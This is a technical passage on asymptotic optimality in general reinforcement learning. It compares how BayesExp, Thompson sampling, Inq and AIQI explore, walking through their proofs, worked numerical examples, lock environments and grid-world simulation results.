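The cost stays low because there is only so much to learn. The agent's total expected information gain over its whole life cannot exceed the entropy of its prior, a measure of how spread out the weights are. A prior that gives the nth environment on the list a weight of 1/(n(n+1)) has an entropy of about 2.05, even though it covers every computable environment. (The entropy can be infinite if the weights fall more slowly, for example like 1/(n (log n)²), so the proof needs a prior for which it is finite.)

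Each exploration phase that begins before time t has an expected gain above ε_t, since the thresholds only fall. With probability 1 the expected gains of all the phases have some finite sum C, so at most C/ε_t phases begin before time t. If the horizon never shrinks, each of them lasts at most H_t(ε_t) steps. The share of time the agent spends exploring is therefore at most

C · H_t(ε_t) / (t · ε_t)

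and it goes to zero if H_t(ε_t)/(t ε_t) does. Leike gives this condition for a version of the agent. Suitable thresholds exist whenever H_t(ε)/t goes to zero for every fixed ε, that is, whenever the horizon grows more slowly than time. The agent can hold its threshold at 1/2 for as long as necessary, then at 1/3, and so on, lowering it only when t has become large enough to keep the ratio small.

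With ε_t = 1/log t, the ratio at step one million is 0.00035 for γ = 0.9. For the weights e^(−√k)/√k, whose horizon grows like √t, the ratio is 0.07 at step one million and 0.0002 at step 10^12. For the weights 1/(k(k+1)), under which no deterministic agent can meet the weak criterion, the ratio goes to infinity for any choice of the thresholds ε_t.

The second part concerns the steps at which the agent does not explore, when no policy has an expected information gain above ε_t over the next horizon. A policy's expected information gain is the posterior-weighted average, over all environments, of the relative entropy between the environment's predictions and the mixture's. The true environment, with posterior weight w, contributes one term to this average, so the relative entropy between its predictions and the mixture's is at most ε_t/w under any policy. If w = 0.1 and ε_t = 0.0002, this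 bound is 0.002, and Pinsker's inequality then implies that the mixture's estimate of any policy's value is within about 0.032 of the truth. The policy with the highest value in the mixture is therefore at most about 0.064 worse than the best policy. With probability 1, w does not go to zero, so the loss goes to zero as ε_t does.

AIXI, by contrast, may stop exploring while its beliefs are accurate only for its own policy.

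Because the gap includes upcoming losses, each phase also affects the steps within one horizon before it. This roughly doubles the phases' contribution to the average gap, which still tends to zero.

BayesExp explores much more purposefully than the agent with random bursts, but its guarantee is no more useful over a realistic time span. With γ = 0.9, thresholds 1/log t and the prior above, the expected number of exploratory steps in the first million is at most about 700, averaged over all environments with the prior as weights. In a particular environment μ with prior weight w(μ), the expected number may be up to 1/w(μ) times as large. For the thousandth environment on the list, this factor is about a million, so the bound becomes 700 million exploratory steps, more than the agent takes in total.

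### Finite classes

Useful rates are available if the class of environments is finite. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) describes an agent, also called BayesExp, for a class of K stochastic environments under geometric discounting. It measures disagreement between predictions directly instead of using information gain. The agent considers the policies that are optimal for the environments it has not yet discarded and for their mixture. If a remaining environment's predictions under one of these policies differ enough from the mixture's, the agent follows that policy for a whole horizon. It keeps a running total of each environment's squared disagreements with the mixture and discards the environment when the total gets too high.

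With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps at which the agent falls short of optimal by more than a chosen gap is at most a constant times K log(K/δ), where the constant depends on the discount factor and the gap. For γ = 0.9, a normalised gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 31 million such steps if K = 2 and 27 billion if K = 1,000. According to the paper, the constant comes from the analysis and the algorithm doesn't use it, so actual performance may be much better in simple cases.

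In general, the bound has to grow with K. One class of environments shows why. Its members differ only in when the better of two actions changes, so an agent has to test the actions again in each of K periods. To be right in all of them with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of tests proportional to log(K/δ) in each period. No agent can do much better than the bound in that class. This explains why no single bound can cover an infinite class such as all computable environments, where K has no limit.

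Optimism is another common way to make an agent explore. The agent acts on whichever remaining model predicts the most reward. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) proved asymptotic optimality for this approach only for finite or compact classes. Roughly, a class is compact if finitely many of its members can approximate all the others as closely as one likes.

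## Building an agent that meets the in-mean criterion

No deterministic agent can meet the in-mean criterion in every computable environment, but Leike and colleagues proved that a randomised agent can. Their agent uses Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for bandits.

### The rule

The agent keeps a posterior over the environments in its class, as AIXI does. It also has a sequence of thresholds ε_1, ε_2, … that falls to zero. It repeats two steps for ever:

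- Draw one environment ρ at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights.
- Follow the optimal policy for ρ for H_t(ε_t) steps, where t is the step of the draw.

With γ = 0.9 and ε_t = 1/t, a period that begins at step 1,000 lasts 66 steps, and one that begins at step one million lasts 132. In 2000, Malcolm Strens suggested, for Markov decision processes, that the agent keep each draw for about as many steps as it needs to plan ahead. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun extended the method to general environments in 2010, making a new draw at every step, but their convergence proof needed a finite class of environments and strong assumptions about the posterior.

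AIXI follows the policy that is best on average over all the environments, whereas the Thompson sampling agent draws one environment and acts for a while as if it were the true one. The two agents behave differently in the environments ν_i, where action 1 begins to give reward at step i, and ν_∞, where it never does. After one failed trial at step 100, a Bayes-optimal agent gives up action 1 for good, but the Thompson sampling agent still has a 1/103 chance of choosing an environment other than ν_∞ each time it draws.

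Suppose the true environment is ν_200 and the agent has not tried action 1 since step 100. With periods of at least 51 steps, the agent takes more than 5,000 steps on average to try it again. When it does, the reward of 1 rules out ν_∞ and every ν_i in which action 1 only starts to give that reward later. In all the remaining environments, action 1 gives that reward from then on, so the agent never goes back to action 0.

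If the true environment is ν_∞, the agent never stops trying action 1, but it does so less and less often. After a failure at step 1,000, the chance of another trial is below 1/1,003 per draw, so the next trial is on average more than 66,000 steps away.

### Why sampling leads to learning

In an informal version of the argument, Leike divides the environments into three groups by how they compare with the true environment μ.

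- For some, the optimal policy is also nearly optimal in μ. Drawing one of these does no harm.
- Others promise more reward than μ offers. If the agent draws one and follows its optimal policy, the rewards are lower than predicted, and the environment loses weight.
- The rest promise less than μ offers. Following their policies may reveal nothing, because μ may behave exactly as they predict there. They lose weight when the agent draws an environment from the first group and does better than they predict.

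The first group always includes μ, so the agent keeps drawing from that group. This sketch is easy to turn into a proof for a deterministic class. It is harder for a stochastic class, because a run of lower-than-expected rewards may be due to chance, and the published proof uses a different argument.

### The proof

The theorem covers any countable class of stochastic environments and any prior that gives each of them positive weight. It has four steps.

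**The posterior weights converge.** If the mixture ξ generated the observations, the expected weight of an environment after the next step would equal its present weight. Each weight would then be a bounded martingale, so it would converge with probability 1. Since ξ gives every event at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it, the weights also converge with probability 1 when μ generates the observations.

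The posterior weight of μ does not converge to zero. When the agent acts in μ, the expected value of 1 divided by that weight never rises, so a large fall is unlikely. If μ has prior weight 0.1, the probability that its posterior weight ever drops below 0.001 is at most 1%. So from some step on, a finite set of environments that includes μ has nearly all the weight, and each environment in the set keeps at least some fixed weight w_min > 0.

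**Predictions along the agent's own path become accurate.** A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that ξ's predictions of what will happen under the agent's own policy converge to μ's. The convergence is in total variation, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities ξ and μ give to any future event goes to zero. Leike and colleagues extend this to the other environments in the posterior. The average distance between these environments' predictions and ξ's, weighted by the posterior, goes to zero in expectation. Any environments that keep their weight must therefore come to make the same predictions about what the agent will see if it continues with its policy.

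**The agent has a minimum chance of following the optimal policy of each environment that keeps its weight.** At each draw, the agent picks any given member of the finite set with probability at least w_min. A horizon that starts in the middle of a period extends past the next draw, so the proof uses the chance of drawing the same environment twice in a row, which is at least w_min². If two environments' predictions differ by d under the drawn environment's optimal policy, they differ by at least w_min² · d under the agent's own policy. With w_min = 0.1, environments whose predictions agree to within 0.0002 under the agent's policy must agree to within 0.02 under each of these optimal policies.

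**Agreement about two policies makes the sampled policy nearly optimal.** Let ρ be the environment that the agent has drawn. With high probability, ρ and μ assign nearly the same value both to μ's optimal policy and to ρ's. If each of these pairs of values differs by at most 3β, then

V_μ(best for μ) ≤ V_ρ(best for μ) + 3β ≤ V_ρ(best for ρ) + 3β ≤ V_μ(best for ρ) + 6β

The middle inequality holds because no policy does better in ρ than ρ's optimal policy. Each 3β consists of 2β for the difference in predictions and β for the rewards beyond the horizon. With β = 0.01, the sampled policy's value is within 0.06 of the best policy's value.

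The proof shows that the probability of any of this going wrong is at most 6δ, where δ and β can be made arbitrarily small. The gap therefore goes to zero in probability, and so in mean. By the regret theorem, the agent then has sublinear regret in recoverable environments if the discount function meets the theorem's conditions.

The agent can meet the criterion without learning which environment it is in. Its posterior concentrates on environments that it cannot distinguish from μ by the actions it takes. The proof needs positive prior weights because it divides by the weight of μ and uses a positive minimum weight over the finite set. It therefore does not cover a continuous family of environments, such as all bandits with arbitrary payout probabilities, where the prior usually gives the true environment a density but zero weight.

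### What the agent explores

The Thompson sampling agent tries only policies that would be optimal in some environment it still considers possible. Suppose one lever always pays 1/2, and a second always pays either 0.1 or 0.2. BayesExp may pull the second lever to find out which amount it pays. The Thompson sampling agent never does, because the first lever is better in both cases. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* argues that reinforcement learning doesn't require learning about every policy, since that includes learning about parts of the environment that the agent already knows to be poor.

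This selectiveness can also be a weakness. The same paper cites work by Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári on a bandit problem in which an agent learns most efficiently by taking actions that are clearly inferior but informative. Thompson sampling almost never takes them. The theorem still holds because it does not limit how long learning takes.

The Thompson sampling agent can also perform poorly early on. Leike and colleagues describe a class of bandits in which arm 1 gives a reward slightly below 1, one unknown arm among n others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With n = 1,000, a reward of 0.95 from arm 1 and γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal policy is to pull arm 1 for ever. The Thompson sampling agent never pulls arm 1, because that arm is not the best in any environment of the class. It tries about 500 other arms on average before it finds the best one, and at 22 steps per arm it goes about 11,000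 steps without reward. It overtakes the Bayes-optimal agent in total reward after about 220,000 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent has a gap of 0.05 at every step, so it fails all three criteria.

A suitable prior can prevent such a slow start. Some classes slightly wider than the computable environments contain the mixture ξ itself. The posterior weight of ξ then never changes, so if its prior weight is 0.99, the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy in 99% of its periods. The theorem still holds because the remaining 1% of draws are enough for the agent to learn.

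### Far-sighted agents

The theorem puts no condition on how the effective horizon grows, whereas the positive results for the weak criterion need it to grow more slowly than time. The proof needs no such limit for two reasons. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers the whole infinite future, so predictions become accurate over any horizon. And the in-mean criterion depends only on the probability that the agent is doing badly at a given step, so how long its mistakes last does not matter.

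Those mistakes can last a very long time. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), a period with threshold 0.1 lasts nine times the agent's age at the draw. An agent that draws at step 1,000 keeps its policy until step 10,000, and its next draw lasts until step 100,000. If that second draw is a lock environment and the true environment is μ without a lock, the agent plays "down" for 90,000 steps, 90% of its steps so far, and receives nothing. The in-mean criterion permits this because the probability of such a draw goes to zero, so for a far-sighted agent the guarantee constrains any single run very little.

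### Why the agent fails the strong criterion

Leike and colleagues use an example developed with Stuart Armstrong to show that their agent does not meet the strong criterion under geometric discounting. In environment ν_∞, the agent starts in a state where action β gives reward 1/2 and keeps it there. Action α gives reward 0 and moves it to a second state. From there, β gives reward 0 and returns it to the start, while another α leads to a longer detour with two unrewarded steps. Environment ν_k is identical up to step k, after which taking α twice from the start lets the agent reach a better state.

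Let ν_∞ be the true environment. Any ν_k that the agent has not yet tested keeps at least its prior weight, so the agent will eventually draw one and take α twice. This double step rules out the environments whose path should already have been open, but untested environments with larger k always remain, so with probability 1 the agent takes the double step infinitely often.

After the first α, the best policy is to go straight back, which costs one unrewarded step and is worth γ/2. The agent will instead take α again, because every environment that recommends the first α also recommends the second, and the agent keeps to its draw. It then has at least two unrewarded steps ahead, so its value is at most γ²/2. The gap is therefore at least

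(γ − γ²)/2

each time. This is 0.045 for γ = 0.9 and 0.125 for γ = 0.5. Since it happens infinitely often, the gap does not converge to zero in almost any run.

The bound counts only the second α, but the agent may lose much more, because it keeps following the drawn policy even after the observations contradict the drawn environment. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, an agent that wrongly draws some ν_i at step 1,000 immediately gets 0 from action 1, then takes it 65 more times. After the first failure, its gap is almost 1/2. It could avoid most of this loss by drawing again as soon as the history contradicts its draw. It would still not meet the strong criterion, because in the two-step example the first α gives reward 0 in every environment, so the agent learns nothing until it has taken the second. Leike and colleagues expect that a new draw at every step would work, under strong assumptions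 about the discount function.

### Does the agent meet the weak criterion?

Published accounts disagree on whether the agent is also weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues say twice in their 2016 paper that they leave the question open, and Leike repeats this in his thesis. In a later summary, Leike and colleagues claim only the in-mean criterion for the agent and name BayesExp as the agent that meets the weak one. Yet Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the 2016 paper had shown the agent to be weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and they repeated the claim in 2020 while defining the weak criterion in the usual way. The 2016 paper contains no such proof. The 2020 paper adds an informal explanation, that the agent tests clearly inferior policies less and less often. But a falling probability of a bad draw limits the time lost only if the agent follows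 each draw for a period that is short compared with its age.

The definitions alone settle some cases that none of these papers settles. One example is the class that contains only μ and its locks, where μ gives a reward of 1/2 for "up" and 0 for "down". If μ is the true environment, the agent draws a lock infinitely often with probability 1.

- With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), a period that starts at step t with threshold ε lasts until step t/ε. If the agent plays "down" throughout, its average gap at the end is at least about (1 − ε)²/4. As the thresholds fall, this approaches 1/4, so the average never settles at zero.
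- With γ = 0.9 and thresholds ε_t = 0.9^t, a period lasts as long as the agent has lived so far. A bad draw then gives a gap of nearly 1/2 for half its life, and the average again returns to about 1/4.

The in-mean criterion holds in both cases, so the 2016 theorem alone cannot imply the weak criterion. These examples use a small class, and the calculation does not carry over directly to the class of all computable environments, because there the agent may also draw environments whose optimal policies play "down" for only part of a period.

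The answer is positive for deterministic environments if the thresholds fall slowly. Take any countable class of them, with γ = 0.9 and ε_t = 1/t, and consider an environment ρ that the history never contradicts. If, at some draw, following the optimal policy of ρ or of μ for the coming period would contradict ρ, the agent has at least a fixed positive probability of drawing the environment with that policy. If this happened infinitely often, the history would contradict ρ with probability 1. So from some draw on, ρ correctly predicts the results of both policies for the whole period, and its optimal policy is nearly optimal in μ. The loss is below 0.02 at every step with at least 44 steps left in the period.

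The probability of drawing any other kind of environment goes to zero, and each period is short compared with the agent's age, so the share of time the agent loses to bad draws goes to zero. The share of each period taken up by its last 44 steps also goes to zero, because the periods keep lengthening, but it falls slowly and is still a third at step one million.

| Discounting | Thresholds ε_t | Class | In-mean | Weak |
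|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1/t | any countable deterministic class | holds | holds |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.9^t | μ and its locks | holds | fails |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | any that fall to zero | μ and its locks | holds | fails |

The argument for deterministic environments does not extend directly to stochastic ones, where a wrong prediction lowers an environment's weight without ruling it out. A small error at the start of a period can also become a large share of what remains near the end. The question that Leike and colleagues left open in 2016 is still unresolved for stochastic environments.

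## An agent that meets the strong criterion by randomising

The Thompson sampling agent fails the strong criterion because it commits itself to each draw. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that one agent that explores without committing itself to anything meets the strong criterion in every computable environment, including stochastic ones, as long as its horizon is bounded. It therefore also meets the other two criteria. The examples in the next three subsections come directly from the definitions, not from a published paper.

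### When the coins are tossed

Take the environment μ with γ = 0.9, so that a full burst is three "downs". Compare two agents at around step one million.

- The first agent tosses one coin whenever it is not in a burst. With probability one in a million, it plays "down" three times.
- The second agent tosses a new coin at every step and plays "down" with probability 1/100.

Each agent has about a one-in-a-million chance of starting three "downs" in a row at any given step. Once the first agent has played one "down", it will certainly play two more, so its gap is 0.095. The second agent's gap stays at 0.005. That agent may still play three "downs" and lose the same 1.5 in reward, but this loss is never likely beforehand, so it never adds much to the gap.

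The second agent plays many single "downs" that never become bursts, and over a long run it loses about 3,000 times as much reward as the first. The second still does better by the strong criterion, because if both agents let their probabilities shrink slowly enough, the first has a gap of 0.095 infinitely often and the second does not.

Suppose someone tosses all the second agent's coins before step 1 and writes the list of results into its program. The distribution of its actions doesn't change, but the agent is now deterministic, like one with a seeded random number generator. Its gap is at least 0.136 just before each run of three "downs" on the list.

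A randomising agent in effect picks one such list at random from a huge collection. After any history, its gap is the average of the gaps for all the lists that agree with the history so far. At step one million, only about one list in a million has three "downs" next, so the average is small even though the gap for those lists is large. The randomising agent can therefore meet the strong criterion even when every list fails it.

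### A lock that takes three steps

Cohen and colleagues say the key advantage of randomising is that the agent can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring goes to zero.

Suppose an agent plays "down" at step t with probability p_t, independently at each step, until "down" pays 1, and then plays "down" forever. The agent's gap in μ at step t is a weighted average of p_t/2, p_{t+1}/2 and so on. If p_t tends to zero, so does the gap.

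To open the lock, the agent has to play three "downs" in a row. With p_t = 1/t it does so only finitely often, for the same reason that single exploratory steps failed earlier. With p_t = t^(−1/3), the probability of a run at steps t, t + 1 and t + 2 is about 1/t. Runs that begin at steps 3, 6, 9 and so on don't overlap, so they are independent, and their probabilities sum to infinity. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, infinitely many of them happen with probability 1, so the agent opens the lock whatever the lock's T.

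| p_t | p_t at step one million | Gap in μ at step one million, at most | Chance of opening a three-step lock from step 1,000 on | The same for a four-step lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 3 billion |
| t^(−1/3) | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1 | at most 0.3 |
| 1/ln t | 0.07 | 0.036 | 1 | 1 |

The agent with t^(−1/3) meets the strong criterion in the class that contains μ and all its three-step locks, the same class in which every deterministic agent with γ = 0.9 fails. If a lock becomes available at step 1,000, the agent has an even chance of opening it by about step 2,200, and a chance of about one in 800 of not having opened it by step one million.

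This agent may fail on a four-step lock, but the schedule 1/ln t works for locks of every fixed length, because the sum of 1/(ln t)^m over all t is infinite for every m.

### Opportunities that a clock misses

With the schedule 1/ln t, the agent succeeds on these locks because it can begin a burst at any time after T. Other environments reward an exploratory action only at particular steps. Cohen and colleagues used such environments to argue against the schedule 1/t, and their argument works against every computable schedule.

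Let the probability p_t of playing "down" depend only on the time step t until "down" first gives a reward. p_t must go to zero, or the agent fails in μ. We can then build an environment in which "up" always gives 1/2 and "down" gives 0, except at steps t_1, t_2, t_3, …, where it gives 1. Let t_i be the first step after t_{i−1} at which p_t is below 1/2^i. The environment's program can find these steps because it can compute p_t. For p_t = 1/ln t, the first five are steps 8, 55, 2,981, about 8.9 million and about 79 trillion.

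The probabilities of playing "down" at these steps add up to less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …. With independent coins, the agent has at least a 28% chance of missing every opportunity. If it does, it sees only what it would have seen in μ, and its gap is close to 0.05 just before each opportunity. The agent therefore fails both the strong and in-mean criteria, though its gap averaged over time still goes to zero because the opportunities are so rare.

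An agent could avoid this by using a schedule that no program can compute. Some functions grow faster than every computable function. If B is one of them, the agent can explore at step t with probability 1/n, where n is the smallest number with B(n) ≥ t. For any computable sequence of opportunities t_1, t_2, …, t_i is below B(i) for all large enough i, so the agent explores at t_i with probability at least 1/i, and these probabilities have an infinite sum. Cohen and colleagues' agent explores according to how much it still expects to learn instead of following a schedule.

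### The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner

Cohen and colleagues call their agent the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. It is Bayesian and, like BayesExp, measures learning by information gain. Its exploration is based on the Knowledge-Seeking Agent that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter described in 2013, which maximises expected information gain and ignores reward.

An expedition of length m is a plan for the next m steps, which may make each action depend on what has happened since the plan began. For each m, Inq works out the expedition with the highest expected information gain. At every step it considers the expeditions it could begin now, and also those it could have begun 1, 2, …, m − 1 steps ago. For each of them, it takes the expedition's next action with probability

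ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a positive constant and the gain is the one expected at the step where the expedition begins. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The first term in the minimum ensures that the probabilities add up to at most 1. At any step there are at most m expeditions of length m to consider, one for each possible starting step, so together they have probability at most

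m × 1/(m²(m+1)) = 1/(m(m+1)) = 1/m − 1/(m+1)

When we sum over all m, everything cancels except the first term, which is 1. One-step expeditions get at most 1/2 of the probability, two-step ones 1/6 and three-step ones 1/12.

The second term makes Inq explore. Take the environment with sparse opportunities, and suppose Inq gives it a posterior weight of 0.001 and gives μ the remaining 0.999. At an ordinary step, playing "down" once would give no information, since both environments predict a reward of 0. At a special step, the result would reveal which environment Inq is in, for an expected information gain of 0.0079. With η = 1, Inq therefore plays "down" there with probability at least 0.0079. If it doesn't, its weights stay the same, and so does the probability at the next special step, even if that is trillions of steps later. On average, it takes at most about 127 special steps for Inq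 to play "down" at one.

Inq has to consider expeditions that began in the past because otherwise it might never complete one. It also must not commit itself to finishing them, because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, its value would plummet infinitely often if it "always got boxed into long expeditions". So at every step Inq randomly decides afresh whether to take the next action of an expedition. The probability ρ stays the same throughout the expedition, so Inq follows all m steps with probability at least ρ^m.

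This is an inefficient way to complete a long expedition. Suppose the alternative to μ is a three-step lock with weight 0.001. The expedition "down, down, down" has an expected gain of 0.0079, so the chance of completing it from a given step is at least 0.0079³, or about one in two million. Longer expeditions may recommend the same actions and raise this chance. The advantage is that Inq's gap in μ stays small even after two "downs", because it will probably play "up" next.

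Cohen and colleagues compare this to human curiosity. People get distracted by a chance to learn something even when they can't see how it would help them, but less easily when learning it would take a long project.

### Why Inq's gap goes to zero

Cohen and colleagues presented the theorem at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2019. The conference version leaves the proofs of the lemmas to an appendix of the longer paper. Like the proof for BayesExp, the proof of this theorem starts from the fact that an agent whose prior has finite entropy can gain only a finite amount of information.

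Fix a length m. At step t, Inq completes the best m-step expedition with probability at least ρ^m, and the expected gain from completing it is at least ρ/η. The next m steps therefore add at least ρ^(m+1)/η to its expected information. If one looks only at every mth step, these stretches don't overlap, so their total can't exceed the entropy of the prior. Adding up the m possible starting points, and allowing for the fact that the true environment μ has only a share w(μ) of the prior, gives

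expected sum of ρ^(m+1) over all t ≤ m · η · entropy / w(μ)

The sum is therefore finite with probability 1, which forces ρ to go to zero for every m.

For example, suppose η = 1, the prior has the weights 1/(n(n+1)) used above for BayesExp (an entropy of about 2.05), and the true environment is the third on the list. The table shows the resulting limit on how often an expedition can be informative enough for its probability to reach the cap.

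| Length m | Cap on ρ | Expected number of steps with ρ at the cap, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 98 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 124 million |
| 22 | 1/11,132 | about 10^96 |

With γ = 0.9, the next 22 steps carry 90% of the remaining discount weight, so the proof guarantees good performance only after an extremely long time, even in an environment near the top of the list.

The total probability of exploring also goes to zero. This needs a separate argument because the total covers infinitely many expedition lengths. By the same cancelling sum as before, expeditions of length 200 or more have a combined probability of at most 1/200. For any step there are at most 19,900 shorter expeditions to consider, and each of their probabilities goes to zero, so their combined probability eventually falls below 1/200 and the total falls below 0.01. The same argument works for any other positive bound.

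The cap for a given m doesn't change over time, so ρ can go to zero only if the expected information gain of the most informative expedition of length m does too. The expected gain of every other plan of that length then also goes to zero. As in the proof for BayesExp, the true environment μ keeps a positive posterior weight, so the agent can accurately predict the results of any plan with little expected gain. For each fixed m, the mixture ξ's predictions for the next m steps therefore approach those of μ under every possible plan, including plans that Inq is unlikely to follow.

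The last part turns accurate predictions into good actions. Choose a tolerance ε and a number of steps m such that the steps after the next m never hold more than a share ε of the remaining weight. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, m is 44. Let "best for ξ" be the Bayes-optimal policy. From some time on,

V_μ(best for μ) ≤ V_ξ(best for μ) + 2ε ≤ V_ξ(best for ξ) + 2ε ≤ V_μ(best for ξ) + 4ε

In the first and last inequalities, one ε covers the steps after the next m and the other covers the remaining prediction errors.

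Inq follows the Bayes-optimal policy for all of the next m steps with probability at least (1 − β)^m, where β is a bound on its probability of exploring. Its gap is therefore at most

4ε + 1/(1 − β)^m − 1

For ε = 0.01, m = 44 and β = 0.0001, this is about 0.044. As ε and β go to zero, so does the gap, with probability 1. (The published derivation applies the bound β to every possible continuation of the history. Strictly, some continuations may violate it, but their total probability goes to zero, which is enough.)

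In the two-step example where Thompson sampling fails, Inq would still take the first step of the detour infinitely often. But the probability that it then turns back would approach 1, so its gap after that first step would shrink to zero.

As with the other agents, the guarantee does not protect Inq from traps.

### Horizons that grow

The proof needs a bounded horizon because it uses the same m at every time t. If the horizon grows, the m that the agent needs grows with t. Inq's beliefs become accurate over any fixed number of future steps, but the proof doesn't show that they become accurate over the next t steps at time t. For example, if the error over the next k steps at time t were min(k/t, 1), it would go to zero for every fixed k but would always be 1 for k = t.

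Inq's exploration also suits short horizons. With the weights e^(−√k)/√k, a full burst at step one million takes 575 steps. At each step, Inq chooses an expedition of that length with probability at most one in 190 million, and it would have to do so 575 times in a row to complete the burst.

Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would fail the strong criterion if the horizon were unbounded. They also "tenuously suspect" that no agent could then meet it in all computable environments. If so, their two assumptions, a computable environment and a bounded horizon, would be as weak as possible. They leave open whether Inq already succeeds with more far-sighted discounting, whether a modified Inq could, and whether the task is impossible. No published answer seems to have appeared since.

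Lock environments alone are not enough to confirm the suspicion. Consider the weights 1/(k(k+1)), whose horizon is proportional to the agent's age, and the class that contains μ and its locks. A full burst that begins at step n now lasts just over n/3 steps. Suppose the agent divides time into periods, each lasting 10% of its age at the start of the period. In each period, independently, it plays "down" throughout with probability 0.1 and "up" otherwise. Once "down" has given reward 1, it plays "down" for ever. A period holds less than 10% of the remaining weight, so in μ the gap is never more than about 0.1, even at the start of a "down" period. Four "down" periods in a row make a full burst, and with probability 1 the agent eventually plays four in a row.

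The agent can repeat this with periods and probabilities of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, keeping each setting until it has had at least an even chance of a full burst. Its gap in μ goes to zero, and it opens every lock with probability 1. So in this class, a randomising agent meets the strong criterion with a horizon for which no deterministic agent meets even the weak criterion in all computable environments. But with the 10% setting, the average wait for four "down" periods in a row is about 11,000 periods, during which the agent's age grows by a factor of about 10^460.

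The construction relies on the agent being able to begin a burst at any time. It does not cover environments with growing horizons and rare opportunities, so Cohen and colleagues may still be right. But a proof would need environments other than simple locks, perhaps of this kind.

### The grid-world tests

The 2019 paper also compares Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simulations. The agent moves around a square grid with one reward dispenser. Whenever it enters the dispenser's cell, it gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The simulations use 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids with γ = 0.99, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

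None of the agents can run exactly as defined, so the tests used approximations. Each agent planned only 6 steps ahead, which limited Inq's expeditions to at most 6 steps. Each agent estimated the value of its options with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations, using 600 samples per decision. Cohen and colleagues set η to 1 after finding that values of 1 or less worked well.

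On the smaller grid, the three agents performed about equally well. On the larger one, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because the Thompson sampling agent often draws an environment in which the dispenser is more than 6 steps away. No plan then yields a reward within its planning horizon, so it acts at random. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to go to the edge of the area they have visited.

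Cohen and colleagues conclude that inquisitiveness is practical and effective when the class of environments is manageable. The tests support this for grid-worlds but have little bearing on the theorem. As they note, exploring a grid-world well just means visiting new cells. The grids contained no locks or rare opportunities, so the tests could not distinguish the strong criterion from the weak one. With γ = 0.99, the next 6 steps hold only about 6% of the remaining discount weight, so every agent planned far short of its effective horizon. The tests also showed no advantage for Inq over BayesExp, the more demanding comparison.

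### Settling for a small lasting gap

In 2026 Kim and Lee proved a result for a weaker version of the strong criterion, called strong asymptotic ε-optimality. An agent meets it if, with probability 1 in every environment of the class, its gap eventually stays below each number greater than ε. When ε = 0, this is the strong criterion.

The agent, AIQI ("Universal AI with Q-Induction"), is model-free, meaning that it predicts its own return for each action it might take without modelling how its environment behaves. The return is the normalised discounted reward over the next H steps. AIQI rounds returns down to a multiple of 1/M and predicts them with a Bayesian mixture of many return-predictors. It explores at a fixed rate, taking a random action with probability τ and otherwise the action with the highest predicted return.

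A return only becomes known H steps later, so AIQI can't learn from the latest ones. It keeps N separate predictors, where N is at least H, and each uses the returns from every Nth step.

The theorem holds under geometric discounting if the parameters meet these conditions:

- τ is at most ε(1 − γ)/10.
- M is at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)).
- H is long enough that the steps after it hold at most a share ε(1 − γ)/10 of the remaining weight.
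- N is at least H + ln(ε/5)/ln γ.

For γ = 0.9 and two actions, this gives the following values.

| ε | τ, at most | M, at least | H, at least | N, at least | Average wait for three given actions in a row by random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 66 | 104 | 8 billion steps |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 88 | 147 | 8 trillion steps |

The proof relies on the constant exploration rate, which gives AIQI at least a fixed probability, at any time, of taking any given sequence of actions of a given length. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, its predictions become accurate for what it actually does, so they must also become accurate after each of these sequences. From then on, AIQI nearly always chooses an action that is nearly the best, given how it will act afterwards. Kim and Lee show that if this is true now and after every possible sequence over the next few dozen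 steps, the agent's value is close to that of the best policy overall. The conditions on the parameters divide the allowed gap ε into five equal parts, for rounding, the cut-off at H steps, random exploration, remaining prediction errors and what happens beyond the sequences considered.

Allowing a lasting gap removes the difficulty with clocks, because the agent can keep exploring at a minimum rate and an environment can't place its opportunities at times when exploration is rare. With τ = 0.001, AIQI tries "down" at each opportunity with probability at least 0.0005, however rare the opportunities are, so it needs at most 2,000 of them on average to try it once. But it never stops losing reward. In μ it plays "down" in at least one step out of 2,000 on average, which leaves a permanent gap of at least 0.00025, though this is far below the 0.1 that the theorem allows.

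The theorem gives a different agent for each ε, whereas the strong criterion requires a single agent whose gap eventually falls below every ε. Lowering τ on a schedule doesn't produce such an agent, because any computable schedule brings back the problem of environments with sparse opportunities. Kim and Lee suggest studying AIQI with more sophisticated exploration, such as that of knowledge-seeking agents.

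Deterministic agents still fail when a small lasting gap is allowed. Kim and Lee write that they fail for every ε below 1/4 and credit this to Lattimore and Hutter, but the 2011 proof doesn't quite show it. In a lock environment the gap is at least 1/4, but in μ a full burst guarantees a gap only slightly above 1/8, which could be within the limit for an agent with ε = 0.2.

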